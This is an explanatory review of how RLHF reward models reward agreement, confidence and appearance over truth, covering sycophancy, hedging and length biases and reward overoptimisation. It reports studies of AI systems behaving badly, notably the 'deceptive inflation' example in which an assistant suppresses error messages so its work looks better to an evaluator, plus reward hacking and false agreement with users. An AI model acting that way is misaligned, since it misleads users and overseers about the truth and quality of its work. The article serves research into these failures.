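# Reward-model misspecification and factual error: does training for helpfulness and engagement make language models less truthful?

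## Training on approval, and the kinds of factual error

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers collect comparisons in which a person picks the better of two answers, train a second model to predict those choices, and adjust the language model so that the second model scores its answers highly. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and developers of chat assistants still use it alongside other techniques. It suits qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as tone or clarity. It is less suited to factual questions, because the comparisons record what people approved of, and people sometimes approve of false answers.

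### The training steps

In pretraining, developers train a language model on a very large body of text to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe the result in reinforcement learning terms: the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model is a policy, meaning a probability distribution over what to write next. After "The color of the sky", the policy picks "is", then "blue". This description lacks a reward. A game of Go ends in a win or a loss, but a conversation has no built-in score, so developers have to build a reward from human data.

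A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025), gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a large pretrained model. Asked to complete a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model correctly produces George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, John McCain and a stray note about the calendar for 2009. The model had already learned the fact, and fine-tuning on example answers trains it to answer questions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and trained InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe became standard, on their answers to some 13,000 prompts (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

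The next step is to collect preference data. Suppose a user writes, "Which ocean is the Java Trench part of? I think it's the Pacific." The model drafts two replies. Reply A corrects the user, rightly naming the Indian Ocean, and reply B agrees that it is the Pacific. A rater marks one as better. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank four to nine replies at a time for about 33,000 prompts. This is efficient because a ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairwise comparisons.

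The reward model turns these verdicts into a score for any reply. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with its output layer replaced by one that gives a single number. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, under which the probability that a rater prefers A to B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

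If the reward model gives reply A a score of 1.5 and reply B a score of 0.5, the difference is 1 and the predicted probability that a rater picks A is about 0.73. With a difference of 2 it is 0.88, and with equal scores it is 0.5. Adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, because only the differences matter. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. In the example that loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, so an unexpected choice changes the scores more than an expected one. The formula has no term for whether a reply is true. The score estimates how a reply will fare with raters, so it tracks the facts only as far as the raters' choices did.

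In the last step the developers optimise the policy. It writes replies to fresh prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. Left unchecked, this can push the policy into strange text that the reward model happens to like, so the developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting point. The quantity to maximise, averaged over the policy's own replies y, is

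s(y) − β · log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where π(y) is the probability that the policy being trained gives to the reply, π₀(y) is the probability before this step, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution of replies has moved from the old one. The best possible policy for this objective has a simple form: it multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(s(y)/β) and rescales so that the total is one. Take two replies that start out equally likely, with scores one point apart. At β = 1 the higher-scoring reply ends up with 73% of the probability, at β = 0.5 with 88%, and at β = 0.1 with more than 99.99%. Lowering β therefore raises the optimisation pressure, and a modest preference in the scores can turn into near-certainty in behaviour. (Some authors, including Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How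 RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use β for the inverse of this quantity, so that in their formulas a larger β means more pressure.)

Two variants are common. Best-of-N sampling leaves the policy unchanged, generates N replies to a prompt, and returns the one with the highest score. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. Its loss is derived from the same Bradley-Terry formula, so the policy still learns what the raters favoured.

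Training recipes have grown since 2022. Lambert describes Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024 that used about a million example answers, about a million preference pairs, and then about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem, for example. In many of the popular open datasets, another language model now provides the preference labels. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems has since taken a growing share of computing, but it requires an answer key, and much of what people discuss with an assistant has none. Training on those topics still usually relies on approval, either from people or simulated by a model.

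### Misspecification is not noise

The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) define a reward as misspecified when it does not rank answers in the same order as the true objective. If the designers would rank the Indian Ocean reply above the Pacific one and the reward model does the reverse, a better optimiser will produce more of the wrong reply. Wang and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The proxy score and the quality of answers usually rise together early in training, but later the score can keep rising when quality does not, a pattern known as overoptimisation.

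Noise is a different problem. Imagine that every rater wants the correct reply, but one verdict in five is a slip of attention. Raters then choose A 80% of the time, and a reward model with enough data puts A ahead by 1.39 points, the logarithm of four to one. The slips shrink the margin and leave the order intact. Now imagine attentive raters, 60% of whom prefer B because it sounds friendlier or because they share the user's mistake. The fitted model puts B ahead by 0.41, and a million further comparisons would only pin that figure down more precisely. More data cures noise. It makes a shared bias easier to learn. (The separation is less clean when data are scarce, since random errors can leave individual false answers with inflated scores for optimisation to exploit.)

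Agreement between raters is a poor guide to whether their errors are random or biased. In the study by Ouyang and colleagues, the contractors who produced training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who produced none agreed 77.3% of the time. These figures show that the judgements were far from random. But two raters who both favour the friendlier reply also agree, so a high rate is compatible with a strong bias. A reward model's accuracy can also be high despite a strong bias, because developers normally measure it against held-out rater verdicts rather than against the facts.

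Some misspecification is deliberate, or at least known in advance. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness when raters compared answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness when raters judged the finished models, because those were what they really cared about. They acknowledged the mismatch and left the harder design decisions to later work. The mix of prompts also matters. Generation tasks such as story-writing made up 45.6% of their customer prompts, brainstorming 11.2%, and open and closed questions 15%. Lambert contrasts choosing between two poems about an optimistic goldfish with naming the president of the United States. Preference is a sensible standard for the poems, which have no correct answer, but one reward model scores both kinds of reply on a single scale.

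None of this shows that approval training makes models less truthful. Raters may mostly recognise and reward correct answers, in which case the training would make models more truthful.

### Truthfulness, honesty and calibration

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) drew the distinction between truthfulness and honesty that most later work uses. A truthful system asserts only what is true, while an honest system asserts only what it believes. Checking truthfulness therefore means comparing a statement with the world, and checking honesty means comparing it with the system's belief. A model that wrongly believes the Java Trench is in the Pacific, and says so, is honest but untruthful. A model that tells one user the trench is in the Pacific, but would tell anyone else it is in the Indian Ocean, is neither truthful nor honest.

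Honesty is harder to measure, since someone has to find out what a model believes, and whether it has beliefs in the human sense is disputed. For that reason, Ouyang and colleagues measured truthfulness instead. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that researchers can sometimes read from a model's internal workings what it assesses as true, and that where they cannot, honesty has no operational definition. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked each model a question three times in neutral wording and counted a consistent answer as its belief; if the answers varied, they treated the model as having none. They then set it a task that gave it a reason to state something false, and compared the statement with the belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation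 of 0.87) but were, if anything, less honest under pressure (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, and the prompts were designed to elicit false statements, so the measured rates of dishonesty are a poor guide to ordinary conversation. The correlations do show that models can have more accurate beliefs without being more honest.

A calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it expresses 70% confidence. A wrong answer such as "Possibly the Pacific, but I'm not sure" still gives the user a reason to look it up. Research on hallucination, the usual name for confident-sounding fabrication, often fails to distinguish hedged errors from confident ones. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited papers from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. The rest could count an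 expression of doubt and a flat falsehood as the same failure.

Writers use the other two words just as inconsistently. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) defines honesty as the capacity to state both what a model believes and what is factually accurate, so its definition includes truthfulness. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), as quoted in the essay *Model Integrity and Character*, applies "truthful" to a model that sincerely asserts only what it believes, which Evans and colleagues would call honesty. Ren and colleagues complain that developers report tests of factual accuracy as tests of honesty, so a model that has only learned more facts appears to have become more honest.

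### One false reply, three possible causes

In the earlier example, a user thinks the Java Trench is in the Pacific, and the assistant replies that it is. The assistant could have arrived at that reply in at least three ways.

The model may lack the right answer however the question is asked, which is a factuality deficit. The trench runs along the southern side of Indonesia, but most of the famous deep trenches are in the Pacific, so a model that has seen little about this one could easily have the wrong ocean or no settled answer. The user's remark then serves as evidence. If the model gives two oceans equal probability, siding with the only person who has offered an opinion is a fair inference and need not involve flattery.

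Alternatively, the model would name the Indian Ocean if asked neutrally, but says Pacific when the user does because training rewarded agreement. Raters preferred agreeable replies, the reward model learned to score them higher, and optimisation made them more probable. "Approval-seeking" here refers to this increase in probability and doesn't imply that the model wishes to please.

The third possibility is coherence-seeking. Here too the model would answer the neutral question correctly, but when "Pacific" is already in the text, a continuation that fits with it is more probable than one that contradicts it. This can happen even if raters never rewarded such answers. Kim and colleagues compare these errors to a well-known slip in people, who readily answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know it was Noah's ark.

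In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) found questions that a model answered correctly in all of six attempts, then changed the surrounding prompt. Mistral-7B, a small open model, placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean under the ordinary prompt, but switched to the Pacific when the researchers added an example and an instruction to be factual and precise. The prompt contained no opinion about the trench, so the model had no user's belief to agree with. If a user had mentioned the Pacific, an observer would probably have attributed the same error to flattery. Across three models and two sets of questions, models gave wrong answers to between 4% and 24% of the questions they had reliably answered correctly before such changes. Most of the highest rates occurred when the prompt already contained false answers.

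Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy as affirming a user's stated or implied view even when it conflicts with the facts. This definition describes a behaviour, not its cause. They distinguish sycophancy from failures of competence, which occur even when the user has signalled no view. But their measure scores whether a reply agrees with a false belief, so it counts a reply that agrees out of ignorance the same as one that agrees because raters liked agreement.

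Existing classifications of error by Simhi and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues separate a model that lacks the answer from one that has it but fails to give it. Kim and colleagues reword the question without adding hints, and if any version produces the right answer, they treat the knowledge as accessible. This test would identify a factuality deficit, although a model that failed every version might still have answered correctly after one more rewording. It would not distinguish approval-seeking from coherence-seeking, because in both cases the model answers "the Indian Ocean" again when the wording is neutral.

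The causes can also combine. A model that does not know the answer could still say that it is unsure. If it answers "the Pacific" because raters marked down hesitant replies, the missing fact is a factuality deficit and the false confidence is approval-seeking. Each cause needs a different repair. Looking the trench up helps a model that never learned where it is, and correcting the reward helps if the reward favoured agreement, but a better reward model may do little to change a habit learned in pretraining. The question therefore has two parts: whether training on approval makes language models less truthful than they would otherwise be, and how much of the error comes from the reward when a trained model states something false.

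## What raters prefer and what the reward model learns from them

A rater who compares two answers about the Java Trench may not know which ocean it is in. If there is no time to look it up, the rater has to judge the answers by their clarity, confidence and detail. These are reasonable clues, because people who know a subject tend to write about it clearly and confidently. But a language model can write this way even when it has the facts wrong.

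### Judging from partial evidence

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) mathematically models RLHF when the AI system in training sees everything that happens but the human evaluator sees only part of it, such as a log file. The evaluator forms a belief about what probably happened and tends to prefer the run with the higher expected value under that belief. A reward model fitted to these choices learns how valuable each run appears to be. Optimising its score then makes the AI system's work look as good as possible to the evaluator, which makes the work good only if the evaluator's belief is accurate.

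Lang and colleagues define two ways that training on evaluators' judgments can go wrong. In deceptive inflation, the trained policy looks better than the truly best policy would, and evaluators overestimate it by more on average. In overjustification, evaluators underestimate the trained policy by less than they would the best one, but it does worse work. They compare this to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how much work got done and leaves no time to plan the next steps. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive. They proved that if the policy that looks best to evaluators is not the truly best one, it must show at least one of these two failures.

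Their main example is an assistant that installs software. After installing a graphics driver, it can stop, try to install CUDA (a toolkit for computing on graphics cards), or try to install CUDA with a command that suppresses error messages. The evaluator sees only the log. If the log mentions only the driver, either the assistant stopped there or the CUDA installation failed with its error messages suppressed. Suppose the evaluator considers these equally likely.

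| What happened after the driver installation | Real value | Value judged from the log |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed successfully | 11 | 11 |
| The assistant stopped | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA failed, error visible | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error suppressed | −5 | −2 |

A suppressed failure is worth one point less than a visible one because the evaluator dislikes concealment. But the evaluator cannot tell a suppressed failure from a decision to stop, so both get the average of 1 and −5.

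If CUDA installs successfully half the time, an open attempt is worth 3.5 on average and also looks worth 3.5. An attempt with errors suppressed is worth 3 but looks worth 4.5, so RLHF selects it, which is deceptive inflation. A more suspicious evaluator would prevent this. If the evaluator gives probability s to a hidden failure, and the penalty for hiding it is r, a silent log looks worth 1 − s(5 + r). Suppression looks better than an open attempt when this exceeds −4, the value of a visible failure, which means s < 5/(5 + r). With r = 1, as in the table, the evaluator's suspicion has to exceed 83% before the open attempt looks better. When Lang and colleagues simulated the training, the policy switched exactly at the threshold given by the formula.

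An evaluator's suspicion can also lead RLHF to select worse behavior. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time and the evaluator's suspicion is 90%. The assistant should stop after installing the driver, which is worth 1, but the evaluator sees a silent log and values it at −4.4. The evaluator correctly values an open attempt to install CUDA at −2.5, so RLHF selects the attempt, which will probably fail, an outcome called overjustification. In a second example, an evaluator who doubts that a quiet installation happened pushes the assistant to print long logs, even though the evaluator dislikes reading them.

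Developers who knew exactly what evaluators believe could account for those beliefs when learning a reward from their feedback. When Lang and colleagues did this in simulation, the policy became optimal in three of four settings. In the fourth, it kept suppressing errors because a successful installation produces the same log with or without suppression, so the feedback was not enough to determine how bad suppression is. Real developers would also have to find out what each rater believes, which is much harder than specifying it in a simulation.

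Factual questions fit the same pattern, and the hidden part is whether the reply is true. Leaving out a doubt resembles suppressing an error message, and piling up detail or sources resembles printing a long log. A chat model may have even more room to do this than the software assistant, because Lang and colleagues assumed that the agent's own statements do not shape what the evaluator sees, whereas a chat reply consists entirely of such statements. Their proofs, which assume idealised evaluators, show only that this can happen. As evidence that it does, they cite experiments by Wen and colleagues on misled evaluators. Experiments are also needed to measure how often raters reward appearance over accuracy.

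### What raters reward

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowdworkers to rate the overall quality of 900 texts, mostly written by language models, and a separate group to mark ten kinds of error in the same texts. They estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most. Factual errors lowered it much less, and crowdworkers agreed less about factual errors than about refusals.

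Crowdworkers' judgements of fact were unreliable. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them a text that a model had written for a different request. The crowdworkers rightly marked these texts as irrelevant, but also as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of the request. Their bad first impression of a text seems to have lowered their ratings of its other qualities.

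Hosking and colleagues instructed models to write either cautiously or authoritatively, then carefully checked a subset of the results themselves. Crowdworkers generally missed factual errors, and missed more in assertive text. They thought the cautious texts contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer. The cautious texts were shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. Ratings of assertiveness and quality also rose together, with a correlation of 0.68. The correlation alone can't show that assertiveness raised the quality ratings, since good answers may simply sound more assured, but it is harder to explain in that way why crowdworkers missed more errors in assertive text.

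*Search Arena* (2025) analysed people's choices between answers from AI systems that search the web. People favoured answers with more citations, even when the cited pages did not support the claims attached to them. Readers can see at a glance how many links an answer has, but to check whether a link supports a claim, they have to open it and read the page. Answers that linked to technology sites, community platforms and social media also tended to get more votes, while those that linked to Wikipedia tended to get fewer.

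People may prefer advice that helps them less, even when they learn whether their answers were right. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) had 98 people judge whether 40 claims were true, with the option of asking for advice in one of eight styles. After each claim, participants learned whether they had been right. Overall, accuracy rose from 56% before advice to 72% after it. Participants' favourite style surrounded the evidence with related but distracting detail. For the claim that nitrogen was discovered in 1772, for example, it explained why a Scottish physician called the gas "noxious air" that year, but left out that he discovered it. This style raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Step-by-step explanations raised it by about 22 points but ranked in the middle for preference, as did plain statements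 of the key evidence.

Participants also became more confident after advice in every style, including the styles that did not significantly improve their accuracy. Each style was used for only five claims, and each claim came with only one style, so some styles may have had easier claims. Sabouri and colleagues describe the experiment as exploratory. It is still unusual in measuring both how much people liked the advice and how much it helped them. The styles ranked differently on the two measures, even though participants could see the results.

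Agreement is another quality that a rater can see without checking anything. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's published preference data and used GPT-4 to label how each pair differed on 23 features. A regression on these labels correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out human choices, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data. Other things being equal, people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's beliefs, and also if it was truthful. No feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. The truthfulness labels include any mistakes GPT-4 made.

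Users are often right, so a small preference for agreement is not necessarily a preference for falsehood. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) therefore grades each agreeable answer in the Anthropic data and two other collections by whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, the size of the effect varied between datasets, and the strongest preferences for agreement often occurred where agreement was appropriate. On this evidence, preference data rewards false agreement only in some cases, depending on the topic, the user and the raters' instructions.

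Sharma and colleagues also studied cases where the user is wrong, using 266 misconceptions. For each one, they prepared a reply that corrected the user with an explanation and a persuasive reply that agreed. Five crowdworkers without internet access compared each pair. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. Because the crowdworkers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, they had no stake in being agreed with, and those who chose the false reply presumably found it more convincing. The test was unusually strong because the researchers had used a reward model to pick each false reply from 4,096 drafts.

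### Where reward models pick the true answer

A reward model can draw on what its underlying language model learned in pretraining as well as on the raters' choices. If the pretraining text covered the Java Trench, the reward model might score an answer that names the right ocean higher, even if some raters got it wrong.

Reward models often rank true answers first. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 475 factual prompts from real users, each with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones. Picking at random would find the accurate answer 25% of the time. The best model found it 87.2% of the time, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the highest-scoring reward model on the whole benchmark, reached 84.6%. Among general-purpose chat models asked to choose the best answer, Claude Opus 4 scored 82.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 67.4%.

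Malik and colleagues collected ordinary answers and answers from models that they had instructed to make subtle factual errors. Two language models judged each answer separately, and the researchers labelled it accurate or inaccurate only if both models agreed. They checked a sample by hand. Requiring agreement probably removed many doubtful cases, which would make the test easier than everyday use, and it cannot catch a mistake that both models make.

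The training data also affected the results. When Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models on public preference data, the Tülu project's data gave better results on factuality, while Skywork's gave better results on safety and on keeping to the topic. Combining the two gave the best average. Two reward models built from the same language model can therefore differ in how well they recognise errors because they learned from different comparisons.

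Long answers are harder to judge. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from answers that often run to thousands of words. For most of it, GPT-4o wrote scoring criteria for each prompt and scored the answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then confirmed that the chosen answer was better than three others. The labels therefore reflect two language models' judgments of overall quality and provide little evidence of whether an answer is true. They are also not very stable. When asked to pick the best of the four answers directly, GPT-4o matched the label on only 46.5% of the question-answering items, although its own scores had helped to produce those labels.

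Huang and colleagues also ran a separate test to isolate factual errors. They inserted about one false statement per 1,000 tokens into answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, using GPT-4o to write each statement to fit the surrounding text. The competing answer was identical except that it had a similar but true statement in the same place. As a judge, GPT-4o preferred the true version less reliably as answers grew longer, and was least accurate when the errors were in the middle. A Skywork reward model was less affected by length, but it was more accurate when errors came near the end than earlier. The test covered only these two models, and GPT-4o had written the errors it was judging.

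### When a false answer scores higher

Scores become less reliable when the true answer is the less appealing one. Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 on their 266 misconceptions. It scored the persuasive false reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure exaggerates the problem because it compares a polished argument with a reply that gives no reasons. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher than the false reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the false reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

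Sharma and colleagues improved the scores somewhat by preceding the conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. The same reward model then chose truthful replies more often, so it must have had some information about which replies were true that its ordinary scores did not fully reflect.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, varied the appealing features one at a time in tests of five open reward models. Three were from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and one was from the Allen Institute for AI, and all four were close to the best open reward models available. The fifth, built on the small language model DeBERTa, represents an earlier generation and scored barely above chance on RewardBench 2.

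They began with expressions of doubt. A reward model that can tell right from wrong should rank four versions of an answer like this:

correct ≥ correct but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong

A hedge makes a correct answer less useful, but it reduces the harm of a wrong one by warning the reader. Fein and colleagues took answers to four sets of questions, covering general knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, and made hedged versions by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the beginning.

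All five reward models got the bottom of the ranking wrong, generally scoring a wrong answer higher without a hedge than with one, although the Allen Institute model did the opposite on one of the four question sets. Hedging only the correct answer lowered the rate at which the models picked it by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Skywork-Llama-8B, which found the accurate answer on 84.6% of the factual prompts in RewardBench 2, scored a hedged correct answer above an unhedged wrong one only 46.3% of the time on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects.

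Suppose a policy has a 60% chance of being right about the Java Trench. If an unhedged answer scores higher than a hedged one whether the answer is right or wrong, then dropping the hedge raises the expected score. The same holds at 90% or 10%, so optimising against these scores would remove expressions of doubt however justified they were.

Fein and colleagues also appended a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer and recorded which version the reward model scored highest. Ideally, a reward model would favour high confidence on questions where it can identify the correct answer, and lower confidence elsewhere. The rank correlation between the confidence level a model favoured and its ability to identify the correct answer was 0.35 for the best model and close to zero for DeBERTa.

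The table gives their main results for each reward model. The first two columns come from grade-school mathematics problems, where the researchers could lengthen a correct solution without changing its answer. The last column covers only questions whose answers the reward model ranked correctly when the user offered no opinion.

| Reward model | Picks the correct solution over a wrong one of similar length | Picks it when it is much longer | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Sides with a user's wrong suggestion |
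|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 30.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 23.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43.1% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58.3% |
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63.3% |

DeBERTa shows the usual preference for long answers. It could not distinguish correct from wrong solutions of similar length, but it usually chose the correct one when that was also the longer one. The four newer models have the opposite bias, apparently because their developers overcorrected when they curated the training data to remove the preference for length. A concise wrong solution beats a long correct one more often than it beats a concise correct one. With the Allen Institute model, it beat the long correct one 44% of the time. A policy trained against either kind of reward model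 would learn a length preference unrelated to whether the mathematics is correct.

The last column is the closest to the Java Trench example. Each of these reward models scored the correct answer highest when the user had no opinion, so failure to recognise that answer does not explain why the model scored agreement with the user's mistake higher in 24% to 63% of cases. The newer models did better than DeBERTa, though in one case only slightly. The reward tilt is the average amount by which a reward model scores false agreement above correction, and it matters once optimisation starts. These percentages show how often agreement scored higher, not by how much, so they do not measure the tilt.

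### Exaggerated preferences and attempts to remove them

Some of these errors may come straight from the raters, but reward models can also exaggerate what raters like. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared reward models' preferences with people's. They used GPT-4o to rewrite answers so that each had more of one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They also rewrote the originals, so that both versions would show the effects of rewriting. For each feature, three people compared the versions in each of 100 pairs, and their majority vote was the standard for the reward models.

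Four reward models disagreed with the human vote in 39.4% of pairs on average, and in more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. A reward model that favours vague answers also favours answers that are harder to check. For example, "exercise supports health" is hard to fault, while a specific claim about how exercise lowers inflammation could turn out to be wrong. However, the vote measured which answers people preferred, not which were true.

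The training data may help explain the exaggeration. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the comparisons used to train these reward models. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, raters preferred it 54.4% of the time. In ordinary answers, technical terms often accompany real expertise, and a comparison does not record which of the two the rater liked. When the researchers isolated the features from the rest of the answer, people slightly disliked them on average (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), but the reward models still favoured them (+0.36).

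With flattery, by contrast, the reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, but chat models acting as judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time, against about 50% for people. Where language models supply the preference labels, new reward models could learn some of this preference even if no human rater shared it. Flattery in this test mostly meant praising the user and their question, which isn't the same as endorsing a factual error.

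Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to fix the reward models by retraining them with additional comparisons in which the version with the unwanted feature was labeled as worse. Overall disagreement with the human vote fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with the largest improvements for vagueness and jargon, but disagreement on flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The reward models had already chosen flattering answers less often than people did, and the retraining widened that gap.

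Fein and colleagues tried a repair that needs no retraining. A reward model represents each answer internally as a long list of numbers, h, and calculates the score from it. The researchers averaged these lists over many hedged answers and over the same answers without the hedge. The difference between the averages gives a direction, p, which they scaled to length one. They then removed the part of h that lies along it:

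h′ = h − (p·h)p

The final layer calculates the score from h′ instead of h, so the presence of a hedge has much less influence on it.

This worked well for expressions of doubt. The average loss of accuracy from hedging a correct answer fell from 22.6 points to roughly zero. The corrected models also tended to favour direct answers to questions they ranked correctly and hedged answers to questions they got wrong, which is close to ideal. As with the request for truthful answers in the Claude 2 experiment, the models already contained useful information that a cruder preference had masked.

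The same method reduced the length bias. With the Allen Institute model, for example, long correct solutions outscored wrong ones 75.5% of the time after the correction, up from 56.2%. In some models, it also reduced a tendency to favour answers because of their position in a list of options. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 changed by no more than one percentage point, so the corrections did little damage elsewhere.

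With this correction, Fein and colleagues could not reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. They also found a weaker bias towards the writing style of particular language models, and had no simple remedy for it. In such cases, trying to remove one bias may only redirect it into another. A hedge is recognisable from its wording alone, but whether agreement deserves a high score depends on whether the user is right, and subtracting a general preference for agreement cannot establish that.

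## What happens when a reward model is optimised too far

A reward model can rank most ordinary answers correctly and still be a poor target for training. While the policy writes the kinds of answer that raters compared, a few overrated answers hardly affect the average. Optimisation makes high-scoring answers more common, including those that score highly because the reward model overrates them. The harder a developer selects for a high score, the larger the share of selected answers that owe their score to an error. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

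### Measuring the decline

To observe this, researchers need a better measure of quality than the reward model's own score at many points during optimisation. Collecting enough human judgements for this is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a second reward model instead of people. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project, called it the "gold" reward model, and treated its scores as the true measure of quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Then they optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

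They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For best-of-N, the divergence depends only on the number of drafts, N, and equals log N − (N − 1)/N, using natural logarithms. It is about 5.9 for 1,000 drafts and about 10 for 60,000. The square root is a convenient scale because, if the drafts' scores follow a bell curve, the best score among N drafts grows roughly with the square root of log N. Selecting with a perfect reward model would then give gains roughly proportional to d.

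With the starting policy's gold score set to zero, two curves fitted the results:

best-of-N: gold score = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficient a describes the gain from optimisation before errors reduce it, and b describes how quickly they reduce it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a = 1 and b = 0.2 in the best-of-N curve.

| d | Drafts needed (N) | Gold score |
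|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.8 |
| 2.5 | about 1,400 | 1.25 (the peak) |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0.8 |
| 5 | about 200 billion | 0 |

With these numbers, the draft the reward model ranks highest out of 24 million is no better than the one it ranks highest out of six. The reinforcement learning curve bends more gently because log d grows more slowly than d. If a = 1 and b = 0.5, which are also invented values, the gold score peaks at d ≈ 2.7 and returns to zero at d ≈ 7.4.

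Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then successfully predicted results for up to 60,000. The value of d at the peak for one method cannot be applied to the other, because reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-N did for the same improvement. The two methods looked more alike when compared at equal proxy scores.

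### Larger reward models, more comparisons and a KL penalty

Larger proxies could be optimised further before the gold score began to fall. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient a stayed about the same for every proxy size, while b shrank as the proxies grew. In the invented example, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d ≈ 2.7 to d ≈ 4.5 and raises the highest gold score from 1.36 to 1.79.

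More preference data also helped, after a slow start. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Beyond that, additional data raised the gold score and reduced the decline, but Gao and colleagues found no tidy formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, later proposed one. They used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The improvement in the gold score grew roughly as

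√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developers allow. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

The smaller of K and log M limits the attainable gain. Once K passes roughly log M, the data provide no more information for further optimisation, which then risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Adding data also has diminishing returns. Doubling the attainable gain requires quadrupling log M, so a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion. The formula also describes only errors caused by too little data. The gold model supplied the labels, with or without random noise, so a mistake shared by raters could not show up as an error in this experiment.

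Over-optimisation was not much worse with a larger policy. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from optimisation because it started from a higher level, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

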